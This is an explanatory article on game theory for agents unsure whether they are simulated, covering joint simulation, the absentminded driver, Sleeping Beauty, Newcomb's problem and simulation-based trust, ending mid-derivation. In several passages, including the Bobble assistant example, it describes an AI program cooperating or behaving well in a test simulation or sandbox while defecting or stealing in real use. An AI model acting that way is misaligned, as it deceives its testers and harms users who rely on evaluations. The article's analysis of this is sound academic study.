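# Agents that cannot tell whether they are in a simulation: commitment and cooperation in games

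## Why a simulated move can carry information

To simulate an agent is to run a copy of it in a replica of its situation and see what it does. People can hardly do this to one another, but they can do it to a computer program if they have its code. Programmers do much the same thing daily when they test software before release. Simulation becomes relevant to game theory when the program interacts with others who care what it will do. A program that takes the possibility of being simulated into account has reason to wonder whether its next move is real or simulated. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) argues that this uncertainty can help agents cooperate. Whether it does depends on what the copy sees and on what anyone does after watching it.

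### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A game, in the technical sense, is any situation in which what each party gets depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The parties are the players, and numbers called payoffs record how much each player values each outcome. The best-known game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story: a prosecutor keeps two accomplices in separate cells and invites each to betray the other. Each player either cooperates (stays silent, in the story) or defects (confesses). Here is the game with one convenient set of payoffs, Row's first in each cell:

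| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for Row either way, and the same is true for Column. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the dilemma requires only that each player pref”er exploiting a cooperator to mutual cooperation, mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and mutual defection to being exploited.

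A strategy is a player's plan for every point at which it might have to choose. A pure strategy specifies one action at each point. A mixed strategy leaves some of the choice to chance, for instance by cooperating with probability 0.9. Mixing does not resolve the dilemma. If Column cooperates with probability *q*, Row can expect 3*q* from cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* from defecting, so defecting is always better by 1 + *q*.

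A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could raise its expected payoff by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. This equilibrium describes the players' incentives, but it is a poor predictor of what people do. When Flood and Dresher had colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, the players did not always defect. John Nash commented that this result was not evidence about a game played once, because in a long series a player can punish or reward the other's earlier moves.

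### Information sets and commitment

The table doesn't show the order of moves. Suppose that Row moves first and Column sees the move before answering. David Hume described such a case. Two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days could help each other with the harvest, but the one whose corn ripens first will have no reason to return the favour. With the payoffs above, Column does better by defecting whether Row has cooperated (5 rather than 3) or defected (1 rather than 0). Row can work this out in advance, so Row defects too. Game theorists call this reasoning, from the last move back to the first, backward induction.

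Now suppose that Column moves second but does not see what Row did. The sequence of events is the same, but Column cannot tell which of two positions it is in. The points in a game that the player to move cannot tell apart form an information set. A strategy assigns one action (or one lottery over actions) to the whole set, because an agent cannot plan to act differently at points that look the same to it. Most of the theory of simulated agents follows from this constraint, because one of those points may lie inside a simulation.

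Commitment means fixing one's strategy in advance in a way that others can observe and rely on. In the earlier version of the game, where Column sees Row's move, suppose Column commits to copying it. Row then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so Row cooperates and both get 3. Column benefits from giving up the chance to get 5 by defecting when Row cooperates.

A promise would not have this effect, because Column would still gain 2 by breaking it after Row moved. The philosopher David Gauthier's "transparent" players, whose intentions are fully visible to others, have the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why anyone should expect them to carry out an intention when they would do better to ignore it. Programs are a more promising case. The philosopher Peter Danielson treats a conditional strategy as an algorithm that defines a kind of player,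 so the player has no later moment at which to reconsider. But the other side still has to find out which algorithm it is facing, either by reading the code, which may be long and obscure, or by running it and watching what it does.

### What a simulation is, and what a copy wants

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, give the fullest account of what happens when players watch simulations of themselves. They use "AI agent" loosely, for anything from a short Python script to a large language model. They require that the agent can act in the situation, that running a copy of its computation faithfully reproduces its behaviour, and that a well-built simulation is indistinguishable to the agent from real play, meaning that it gives the agent exactly the observations it would have in real play.

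Real play is the one run of the game whose moves determine the payoffs. It doesn't have to involve anything physical. For a program that trades shares, the market is the real world, because its trades there determine its payoffs.

The analysis also assumes that agents care only about real outcomes. A copy that defects on another inside a simulation does not collect a payoff of 5, and it does not behave as though it had. A simulated move matters only through its effect on what others do in real play after seeing it. Kovarik and colleagues defend the assumption on practical grounds, arguing that someone who builds an agent to negotiate a contract or manage a fund wants results in the world and will naturally instruct the agent accordingly. They take no position on whether events in virtual worlds can matter for their own sake, as the philosopher David Chalmers argues they can. The assumption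 also makes cooperation harder, since punishments and prizes that exist only inside the simulation cannot influence a copy's behavior.

A single simulation gives limited information about an agent that chooses its moves partly at random. If the agent cooperates nine times in ten, one run will most likely show it cooperating and give no sign that it sometimes doesn't.

### Watching one simulation, then playing

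Kovarik and colleagues begin with the most obvious use of simulation. Two agents play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Before they move, a device runs their source code against each other in the same game and shows the result on a screen. The simulated agents play without such a device. The real agents see the result and then choose their own moves, and only these moves count toward payoffs.

Each agent can distinguish five situations: there is no screen, or there is a screen showing one of the four possible results. A pure strategy specifies an action for each situation, so each player has 2⁵ = 32 pure strategies. One that looks promising is matching, in which an agent cooperates if there is no screen and otherwise does whatever the other agent's copy did. If both agents match, the copies cooperate, the screen shows mutual cooperation, and the real agents cooperate and get 3 each.

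Suppose both players plan to match, and Row then changes one part of its plan. Row still cooperates when there is no screen, but now defects after seeing mutual cooperation on one. The screen still shows mutual cooperation, because Row's copy still cooperates. Column follows the screen and cooperates, so Row gets 5. Both players matching is therefore not an equilibrium.

More elaborate plans fail for the same reason:

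1. Take any result that has some chance of appearing on the screen, given the two strategies. Let *q* be the probability that Column cooperates in real play after that result.
2. Row has now seen the result and can do nothing to change *q*. The simulation is over, and Column will choose without seeing Row's real move.
3. Row therefore faces the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, with 3*q* for cooperating and 1 + 4*q* for defecting.
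4. Any strategy that has Row cooperating at this point, even occasionally, would do better with that part changed. The same holds for Column.

So in every equilibrium the real agents defect after whatever they actually see, and get 1 each. There are many such equilibria because the simulated moves don't themselves affect the payoffs. In one of them, both simulated copies cooperate, the screen shows mutual cooperation, and both real agents then defect, so the cooperation on the screen is no evidence that either agent will cooperate.

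Kovarik and colleagues compare the arrangement to a Prisoner's Dilemma played twice in which only the second round counts toward the payoff. Players who know which round is last have no reason to cooperate in it, so they cannot reward anything that happened earlier. Adding more simulations does not help if everyone knows how many there will be. Suppose the device always runs exactly three, one inside another, and each pair of agents sees the results of all the simulations nested below it. Any pair that sees three results knows it is the real one and defects. Kovarik and colleagues work through this case in an appendix and find that it reduces to the original game, so the simulations "would not help at all".

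### Stakes without influence

The problem is that the copy can tell it is a copy because it sees no screen. Against an opponent that matches the copy's move, the copy's cooperation leads the opponent to cooperate in real play. But the copy knows it loses nothing by cooperating, so an agent that plans to defect in real play can let its copy cooperate. The real agent has something at stake but can't influence the opponent, who won't see its move in time to respond. Because the two situations look different to the agent, they belong to different information sets, and one strategy can prescribe opposite moves for them.

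A simulated move is informative only if the copy making it cannot rule out being real. Simulation and real play then fall in the same information set, so the agent behaves the same way in both or, if it randomises, draws its move from the same probability distribution. The simulated move has influence only if someone acts on it, so even a perfect simulation leaves incentives unchanged if nobody reads the result.

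The requirement that an agent be unsure whether it is in a simulation applies to agents that would exploit the difference if they could. A three-line script that cooperates whatever its input would show its true behaviour in even the crudest simulation. Kovarik and colleagues say what follows if an agent is rational in the game-theoretic sense, but do not claim that AI agents generally are. However, an observer who sees only the result of the simulation cannot distinguish the harmless script from an agent that cooperates because it has noticed that it is a copy.

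Column can be unsure whether it is being simulated while Row also responds to what the simulation does. Suppose that, in the version of the game where Row moves first, Row begins by running a copy of Column that sees Row cooperate. Row then makes a real cooperative move only if the copy cooperated. When Column sees Row cooperate, it can't tell whether it is the copy or the original, so it needs one plan for both. If it plans to defect, Row learns this from the copy and defects, and Column gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get by planning to cooperate. Column's simulated move therefore works much like a commitment, provided that Row's simulation is accurate and Column expects Row to run it.

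When both agents watch the same simulation, it is harder to keep them unsure whether they are simulated. If only the real agents have a simulation to watch, they can infer that they are real. To restore the uncertainty, recursive joint simulation must give the copies simulations to watch as well, and no agent can know for certain where the series ends.

### Signals, similar reasoners and simulated humans

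A screen that both players consult before acting resembles the signals in a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann described in 1974 and game theorists have studied since. The players observe linked signals from an outside source, such as a traffic light, and follow a plan that depends on those signals. The plan is an equilibrium if no player gains by departing from it. Drivers at a crossing do better with a light than by guessing. Signals don't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting pays at least 1 more than cooperating whatever a player concludes about the other from its signal. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore for both players to always defect.

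The result of a simulation depends on what the simulated agent does, whereas a traffic light does not change colour according to what a driver would do on seeing it. In the single joint simulation, however, the result is already fixed when the real agents see it, so it is no more useful to them than a traffic light. The situation is different for an agent that may still be the simulated copy, because its current choice may determine what the other agent does in the real game.

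People also often confuse cooperation through simulation with cooperation between similar reasoners, which Douglas Hofstadter named superrationality. An AI system that meets an opponent trained by the same algorithm on much the same data might reason that the opponent will probably choose as it does. If the two choices agree with probability *m*, whichever choice the system makes, its expected payoff is 3*m* if it cooperates and *m* + 5(1 − *m*) = 5 − 4*m* if it defects. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff when *m* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

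Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. Evidential decision theorists accept the calculation because they judge an action by what one should expect given that one takes it. Causal decision theorists reply that the agent's choice does not cause the other's, and that defecting gives the agent a better outcome whatever the other does. They divide in the same way over Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave a visible thousand dollars alone.

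Simulation offers a reason to cooperate that does not depend on how that dispute is resolved. Someone observes the copy's move and responds to it, so the move causes the response in the ordinary sense. The two agents also don't have to be alike. Kovarik and colleagues count this independence from contested decision theory as an advantage of their mechanism. The advantage seems real, although how likely an agent should think it is to be the copy (a question of self-locating belief) is also disputed.

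An AI agent's doubt about whether it is in a simulation can also be confused with the question of whether humans live in one. In his simulation argument, Nick Bostrom starts from the possibility that people will one day simulate vast numbers of human lives, and asks whether we should then expect to be among the simulated. Someone who learned that they were simulated would have to revise most of their beliefs about the world, and still wouldn't know who was running the simulation or why. An AI agent's doubt can be much narrower. The agent may know all about the device, the game and the other player, and be unsure only of which copy it is.

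The agent also has good grounds to doubt whether its situation is real, since somebody really is running copies of it. An AI agent perceives its surroundings through a stream of bits, which could in principle be identical in a simulation and in reality. Kovarik and colleagues give this answer to the objection that a conscious being could always tell its own experience from a simulated one. Even if a conscious machine could tell, plenty of simpler programs already go through tests that they cannot distinguish from deployment. Kovarik and colleagues prefer to ask for which agents and tasks an indistinguishable simulation is possible. Such a simulation is easy to build for a program that receives a list of numbers and returns one number. An agent with access to its owner's online bank account is much harder to simulate, because the simulation has to include a convincing replica of the bank.

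## Reasoning about which copy one is

An agent's belief about whether it is the copy or the original is a self-locating belief, meaning a belief about which copy one is, or at which point one stands, rather than about what the world is like. An agent that is unsure can deal with its doubt in two ways. It can choose a strategy ex ante, before the game starts, by comparing how well each strategy does over the whole game. Or it can wait until it has to act, then weigh the chance that it is the copy against the chance that it is the original. Whether the two methods give the same answer depends on how the agent counts its copies and on what it takes itself to control.

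### The absentminded driver

A player has imperfect recall when, at a later move, it lacks access to something it knew or did earlier. This does not require forgetting in the ordinary sense. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, mention an older reading in which the player is an organisation whose members act at different times on one set of instructions. A program run first in a simulation and then for real is in much the same position. The real instance generally has no access to what the simulated one saw, as Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues point out in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023).

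Absentmindedness is a form of imperfect recall in which one run of the game passes through the same information set more than once. An agent that acts in a simulation and then acts for real on identical observations is absentminded in this sense, however much memory it has, because a single run contains both moves.

In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, a man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a dangerous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

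Suppose first that he cannot randomise. Always exiting gives him 0 and always continuing gives him 1, so he plans to continue. But when he reaches an exit with this plan in mind, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving now seems to be worth 2 on average. He wants to change his plan although his preferences are the same and he has learned nothing, since he knew all along that he would reach an exit. If he then realises that he would have left at the first exit too, he must conclude that this is the first exit and that he should continue. That returns him to his original plan, and the same reasoning applies again.

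He does better by randomising. Let *p* be the probability that he continues at any exit. He gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so the plan is worth

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

His expected payoff is highest where 4 − 6*p* = 0, so he should continue with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit would give him 1.25.

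Under the same plan, every trip reaches the first exit and two trips in three reach the second, so three of every five arrivals are at the first. When he arrives at an exit, his credence (degree of belief) that it is the first should therefore be 3/5. Suppose he also assumes that he will follow the plan at the other exit, whatever he does at this one.

- If he exits now, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, for an expected 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.
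- If he continues from the first exit, he reaches the second, where the plan gives him 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. The expected payoff is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

If the driver plans to continue with probability *p*, exiting is worth 4*p*/(1 + *p*) and continuing is worth (4 − 2*p*)/(1 + *p*). These values are equal only when *p* = 2/3, so that is the only plan he has no reason to depart from. If *p* is higher he would rather exit, and if it is lower he would rather continue.

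### What the driver controls

The calculation works because the driver treats his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. If he thinks instead that he can now choose one lottery for this exit and any later one, he will want to continue with probability 1/3 rather than 2/3. On that assumption, the only plan he would never want to revise is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of 32/27 (about 1.19) when he evaluates it at the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein presented the conflict between the driver's plan at the bar and his preference at the exit as a paradox.

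Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations at the planning stage and the action stage differ but do not conflict. They argue that a driver can determine only the action at the intersection where he is, though he knows that the same reasoning applies at the other. He can coordinate the two actions only before he sets out. On this view the 1.6 calculation is correct, and the best plan passes the test.

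Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) called these assumptions plausible but not compulsory in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their answer to a symposium on the problem. They asked why the driver, if identical circumstances are going to recur, should regard a change of action now as a one-off that tells him nothing about what he will do next time. The question has some force for computer programs, because two copies that receive the same input run the same reasoning. But neither side proposes that the driver should abandon the plan he made in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein say in their original paper that following the best ex ante plan is obviously the right rule of behaviour, and they doubt only that reasoning at the exit must lead back to it.

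In his contribution to the symposium, Itzhak Gilboa recast the driver as two separate agents, each equally likely to be the one at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein objected that this game has an extra equilibrium in which one agent exits and the other continues. Its average payoff is 2, which is more than the single driver can get from any plan. Two copies of one program couldn't reach this equilibrium either unless something distinguished them.

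The driver also values the trip more highly at an exit (1.6) than at the bar (4/3). Joseph Halpern and Adam Grove noted that, once on the road, he would therefore refuse an offer to quit that he had thought fair when he left. The higher figure comes from counting arrivals at exits rather than trips. A trip that ends at the first exit has a payoff of zero and contains one arrival, while every other trip has a positive payoff and contains two arrivals, so it counts twice as much. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) accept that absentmindedness can change probabilities without new information, but they treat this as separate from the driver's choice and repeat that his best plan remains optimal at the exits.

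### Sleeping Beauty and the rules for counting copies

The credence of 3/5 came from a controversial rule. Philosophers argue about it through the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga introduced to the literature in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of the waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She cannot tell the wakings apart. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

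*Generalised thirding* gives each position a credence equal to the expected number of visits to it divided by the expected number of visits to the whole information set. In Sleeping Beauty, heads-Monday, tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday each have 1/2 an expected visit, for a total of 3/2, so each gets a credence of 1/3. The driver's credence of 3/5 follows from the same rule.

Under *double halfing*, an agent's credence in a run of the game is the run's probability given that it reaches the information set at least once, regardless of how many times it does so. Both of Beauty's runs reach the set, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. If she then learns that it is Monday, she is in a new information set that both runs also reach, so her credence is still 1/2.

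*Single halfing* also assigns 1/2 to heads, but divides the other half equally between tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, she rules out tails-Tuesday and rescales the remaining probabilities, so heads rises to (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *simple dutch books versus sleeping beauty halfers* derives the same figure. This result is awkward because the experimenters could delay the toss until Monday night, and Beauty would then be two-thirds confident that a fair coin not yet tossed would land heads.

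| Rule | Credence in heads on waking | Credence in heads on learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised thirding | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Double halfing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Single halfing | 1/2 | 2/3 |

All three rules split credence evenly between copies within the same run, and Elga later defended this even split with the case of Dr Evil. The rules differ in how they compare runs that contain different numbers of copies. Simulated agents face this question whenever the number of simulations is uncertain. An agent in a nested series of simulations can also count visits in the same way to work out how deep it probably is.

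### Which rule suits which decision theory

Piccione and Rubinstein imagine offering the sleeper, at every waking, a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. A halfer who considers only the present bet expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But on tails she accepts twice, so she expects to lose 45 cents over the whole experiment (1/2 × $1.10 − 1/2 × $2 = −$0.45). A thirder rejects the bet, since 1/3 × $1.10 is less than 2/3 × $1.

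The halfer can avoid this loss by adopting evidential decision theory. She then treats accepting the bet now as evidence that she accepts it at every waking in the same information set, so she counts the tails loss as $2 and declines.

A thirder who reasoned evidentially would count the second tails waking twice, once in her credence and once in her estimate of what her choice implies. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) gives an example in which Left pays 5 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays 2 at each waking if it landed tails. Before the coin toss, always choosing Left has an expected value of 2.5 and always choosing Right has an expected value of 2. The evidential thirder values Left at 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 and Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3, so she picks Right.

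Causal decision theory pairs with generalised thirding, and evidential decision theory with double halfing. Under either pairing, a plan that is best ex ante is also stable from the inside. Piccione and Rubinstein proved this for the causal pairing. Tewolde and colleagues credit the full result to a 2022 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer, which also shows that every plan stable for the evidential pairing is stable for the causal one. The causal result holds because a small increase in an action's probability applies at every visit to the information set, so its ex ante effect is the expected number of visits times the average effect of changing one visit. Thirding gives the right weights for that average.

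Single halfing fits neither theory. Suppose a single halfer learns that it is Monday and is offered a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $1.50 on tails. Her credence in heads is then 2/3, so she expects to gain about 17 cents. But each run has only one Monday waking, so her stake counts once under either theory, and the bet loses 25 cents on average.

The mismatch also appears in the driver's case. The best plan is to continue two times in three, and under that plan a halfer's credence in being at the first exit is 2/3. If he considers only his present action, exiting is worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he abandons the plan. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, a draft, argues that the paradox depends on thirding and disappears for halfers. Piccione and Rubinstein thought that it survived either way. Under the definitions of Tewolde and colleagues, the paradox disappears if the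 halfer also reasons evidentially, because at an exit he then gives each plan the same value as he did in the bar, 4*p* − 3*p*².

The evidential pairing's guarantee assumes that a choice is evidence only about choices in the same information set. Two wakings that differ only trivially, such as in the colour of the wall, belong to different information sets, but a choice at one is still good evidence about the other. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* shows that the evidential halfer can go wrong in such cases. Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs a variant in which evidential reasoners, whether halfers or thirders, accept a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. Simulated agents may often see slightly different inputs, so this problem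 could well arise in practice. The causal pairing avoids it because a causal reasoner ignores that kind of evidence.

The causal approach also extends to games with several players, where ordinary equilibria may not exist if players have imperfect recall. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, define versions of equilibrium in which each player takes its own behaviour at other moments as given, and prove that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium.

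### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the chooser

In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists normally take both boxes, because the predictor has already filled the closed one or left it empty. But the predictor might make its prediction by simulating the chooser. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies what follows if it does, and cites earlier versions of the idea by Scott Aaronson (2005), Radford Neal (2006) and Jessica Taylor (2016), among others.

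Suppose the chooser gives credence 1/2 to being the simulated copy and 1/2 to being real. If it is the copy, taking only the closed box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real one. If it is real, leaving the other box costs it $1,000. The expected advantage of taking one box is

1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500.

A causal reasoner who cares about the real payout therefore takes one box. With these amounts, it does so whenever it assigns a probability above 1 in 1,001 to being the copy.

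The counting rules matter when the predictor is less reliable. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time. It tosses a coin: on heads it fills the closed box at random, and on tails it simulates the chooser and fills the box only if the copy takes one box. This has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, with one instance of the chooser on heads and two on tails. A thirder's credence in being the copy is 1/3 and a halfer's is 1/4. With the usual amounts in the boxes, both take one box.

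The thirder and the halfer can choose differently if the visible box holds $400,000. Taking one box is then worth $750,000 ex ante, and taking both is worth $650,000. The thirder calculates the advantage of taking one box as 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000, or about $67,000, so she takes one. The halfer, if she also reasons causally, calculates it as 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000, or −$50,000, so she takes both.

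A predictor that always simulates the chooser but acts against the result a quarter of the time behaves identically to this one from the outside. Every run now contains one copy and one original, so halfers and thirders both assign probability 1/2 to being the copy, and the copy's choice shifts the chance of a full box by 50 percentage points. One-boxing now has an expected payoff $50,000 higher than two-boxing, so the halfer switches to one-boxing, although nothing that affects any policy's payout has changed. The thirder takes one box in both cases. Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that, for causal thirders, the set of stable policies doesn't depend on which simulation process is assumed to produce a given pattern of prediction.

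### What the argument assumes

The copy must have the same evidence as the original, because a chooser that can tell the two situations apart can plan to take one box when simulated and both when real, and collect $1,001,000. The copy and the original must also each be unable to rule out being the other. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* considers players who are confused at one point but not at the other, such as a driver who would recognise the first exit but, at the second, can't rule out being at the first. For such players, a plan that is best ex ante can be suboptimal when they act.

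The copy must also want the original to have the money. That is a natural assumption about a program built to get results in the world, but a strong one about people. A woman who thinks she may be a simulation that will end in a minute might think of the million as going to somebody else. If she cares only about what happens to her, one-boxing gains her nothing if she is the copy and costs her $1,000 if she is the original, so she takes both boxes.

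The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the predictor really simulates the chooser. It might instead rely on a psychological profile or the chooser's DNA. A DNA test doesn't reproduce the chooser's reasoning, so it is hard to see what would count as the copy. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the chooser should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway. On their proposal, what counts as oneself depends only on behaviour or function, and an accurate prediction matches the chooser's behaviour exactly.

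Cooper and colleagues then ask how far other kinds of dependence can be treated as if they came from simulations. This works exactly if the predictor's behaviour is a suitable polynomial in the chooser's probabilities, because such a polynomial describes what someone would do after sampling the chooser's action a fixed number of times. Simulation models can approximate other continuous dependence, but the approach can fail when the dependence is discontinuous, as with a predictor that fills the box only for choosers who are certain to take one box. They show that in some discontinuous cases no reasonable theory of self-locating belief will reconcile causal reasoning with the best policy.

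In one of their examples, the translation becomes quite strange. Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who decides twice, with her memory erased in between. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if she alone defects, 0 if she alone cooperates and 2 if both defect. She believes that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

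Theodora would behave in exactly this way if, on each occasion, she ran three copies of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea reasons with credence 6/7 that she is in a simulation. Three policies are stable for her. Always defecting is worth about 2.08. Cooperating with probability 0.88 is worth 2.19, the most of any policy, and cooperating with probability 0.36 is worth 1.68, the least of any policy.

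One difficulty is that the best plan is stable from the inside but other plans can be too, so an agent that reasons its way to a stable plan may have found a very bad one. Another is that Theodora runs no simulations, so Dorothea gives 6/7 credence to being in a position that nobody occupies. She adopts this credence because it makes causal reasoning compatible with the best policy, but an agent that already accepts that policy doesn't need it and has little reason to adopt it if it rejects the policy. The argument for one-boxing is much more convincing when the predictor has the chooser's code and runs it.

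### How hard the best plan is to find

Since an agent reasoning during the game can settle on a poor plan, it could instead compute the best one in advance. For the driver this meant maximising 4*p* − 3*p*². In general, the value of a strategy is a polynomial in the probabilities it assigns to actions, and repeated visits to an information set raise the polynomial's degree. Conversely, one can turn any polynomial into a decision problem with imperfect recall. Maximising such polynomials is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case, and computer scientists doubt that one exists. Tewolde and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-hard even with a single information set and at most three moves per game. Efficient algorithms can find the best plan when the agent has perfect recall.

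A less ambitious aim is to find a plan that is stable for a causal thirder. These plans are exactly the points where no small change in the probabilities raises the value to first order, so standard hill-climbing methods can search for them. Finding one can still be hard in the worst case, and the plan found may have a low value. In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, an agent moves twice, choosing left, right or centre each time, and doesn't remember its first move. It earns 5 if it goes left and then right, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing centre is stable because changing only one of the two moves can't produce the winning sequence, but it earns nothing. Choosing left or right with equal probability earns 5/4 on average.

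In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on 61 problem instances of three types: random trees, searches in which privacy rules force the agent to forget, and simulation problems, in which someone may test an AI agent with imperfect recall before deploying it. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best plan when it finishes, finished on only 28 per cent of the instances. It failed on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 positions and on the other two types with more than about 20,000.

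The hill-climbing methods worked on problems with millions of positions. Besides versions of gradient descent, the researchers tried regret matching, a technique from poker programs that keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done and plays actions in proportion to those totals. One variant found the best value of any method tested, or tied for it, in 70 per cent of the instances, compared with 44 per cent for plain gradient descent. The paper claims speed gains that often reach orders of magnitude, but the gains on the simulation problems in its main results are much smaller. On the largest of these problems, with four million positions, that variant took 7 minutes and gradient descent took 45, and their plans had equal value.

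In the main results, whenever Gurobi finished and so established the true optimum, the faster methods had also found it. This is encouraging, but Gurobi finished mostly on the smaller problems, and Tewolde and colleagues also construct a case in which all their gradient and regret-matching methods settle on a plan arbitrarily far below the best. They tested only game trees small enough to write out in full, and they leave larger problems, which would need reinforcement learning, to future work.

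## When one player can simulate the other

The predictor in Newcomb's problem follows a fixed rule, but someone who simulates a program to decide whether to deal with it has their own interests. Running the copy takes money or time, so they will do it only if the result seems worth it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to learn what the other is going to do. The other player knows that this is possible but not whether it has happened.

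### Paying to see the other's move

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the assistant does its job, it earns a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble could have told the assistant to fake a malfunction and keep all $150,000. Alice expects this and leaves her money in the bank. Bobble then shares part of the assistant's source code, so Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and see whether it steals.

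The general model takes any game in which two players choose at the same time from finite lists of actions, and gives one player an extra action: pay a cost *c*, learn the other's action, and play the best reply to it. The simulator learns the exact action, even if the other player's program chooses partly at random. Since the simulator always plays its best reply, it can't threaten to do something that would leave it worse off when the time came. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption limits where their results apply.

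Simulation turns the other player's choice into a commitment. If Alice simulates, she knows what the assistant will do before she moves, so Bobble's choice of program affects her as a binding public announcement would. Economists call a player who commits first a Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who showed in 1934 that a firm can raise its profit by fixing a large output before its rival chooses. Unlike an ordinary leader, who knows that the follower is watching, Bobble doesn't know whether Alice is simulating, and Alice has to pay to make the commitment visible.

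As with any simulated move, this works only if the copy acts as the original would. If the assistant could behave differently in the sandbox, Bobble could have it behave well there and steal outside. The model therefore assumes that the assistant either can't find out that it is in a simulation or can't react to finding out. Alice also has to simulate the program she will really deal with, and Kovařík and colleagues warn that Bobble might give her fake code or change the code after sharing it.

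### The trust game

The two players are a truster and a trustee. If the truster walks away, both get 0. If it trusts, it gains *a* when the trustee honours that trust and loses *b* when the trustee betrays it. The trustee gets *r* for honouring trust and a larger amount *t* for betraying it. A truster who simulates the trustee trusts it only if the simulated copy honours trust, which gives the last row of the table. The truster's payoff comes first in each cell.

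| | Trustee honours | Trustee betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust blindly** | *a*, *r* | −*b*, *t* |
| **Walk away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Simulate** | *a* − *c*, *r* | −*c*, 0 |

Without the last row, the trustee betrays whenever the truster trusts it, so the truster walks away and both get nothing. With it, there can be an equilibrium in which the truster sometimes simulates and otherwise trusts blindly:

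1. Let β be the probability that the trustee betrays. Trusting blindly is worth (1 − β)*a* − β*b*, and simulating is worth (1 − β)*a* − *c*. The truster is willing to do either only if these are equal, so β*b* = *c* and β = *c*/*b*.
2. Let *s* be the probability that the truster simulates. The trustee gets *r* by honouring in either case. By betraying it gets *t* from a truster who trusts blindly and 0 from one who simulates, or (1 − *s*)*t* on average. These are equal if *s* = 1 − *r*/*t*.
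3. The truster's expected payoff is then (1 − *c*/*b*)*a* − *c*. This beats walking away if *c* is below *ab*/(*a* + *b*).

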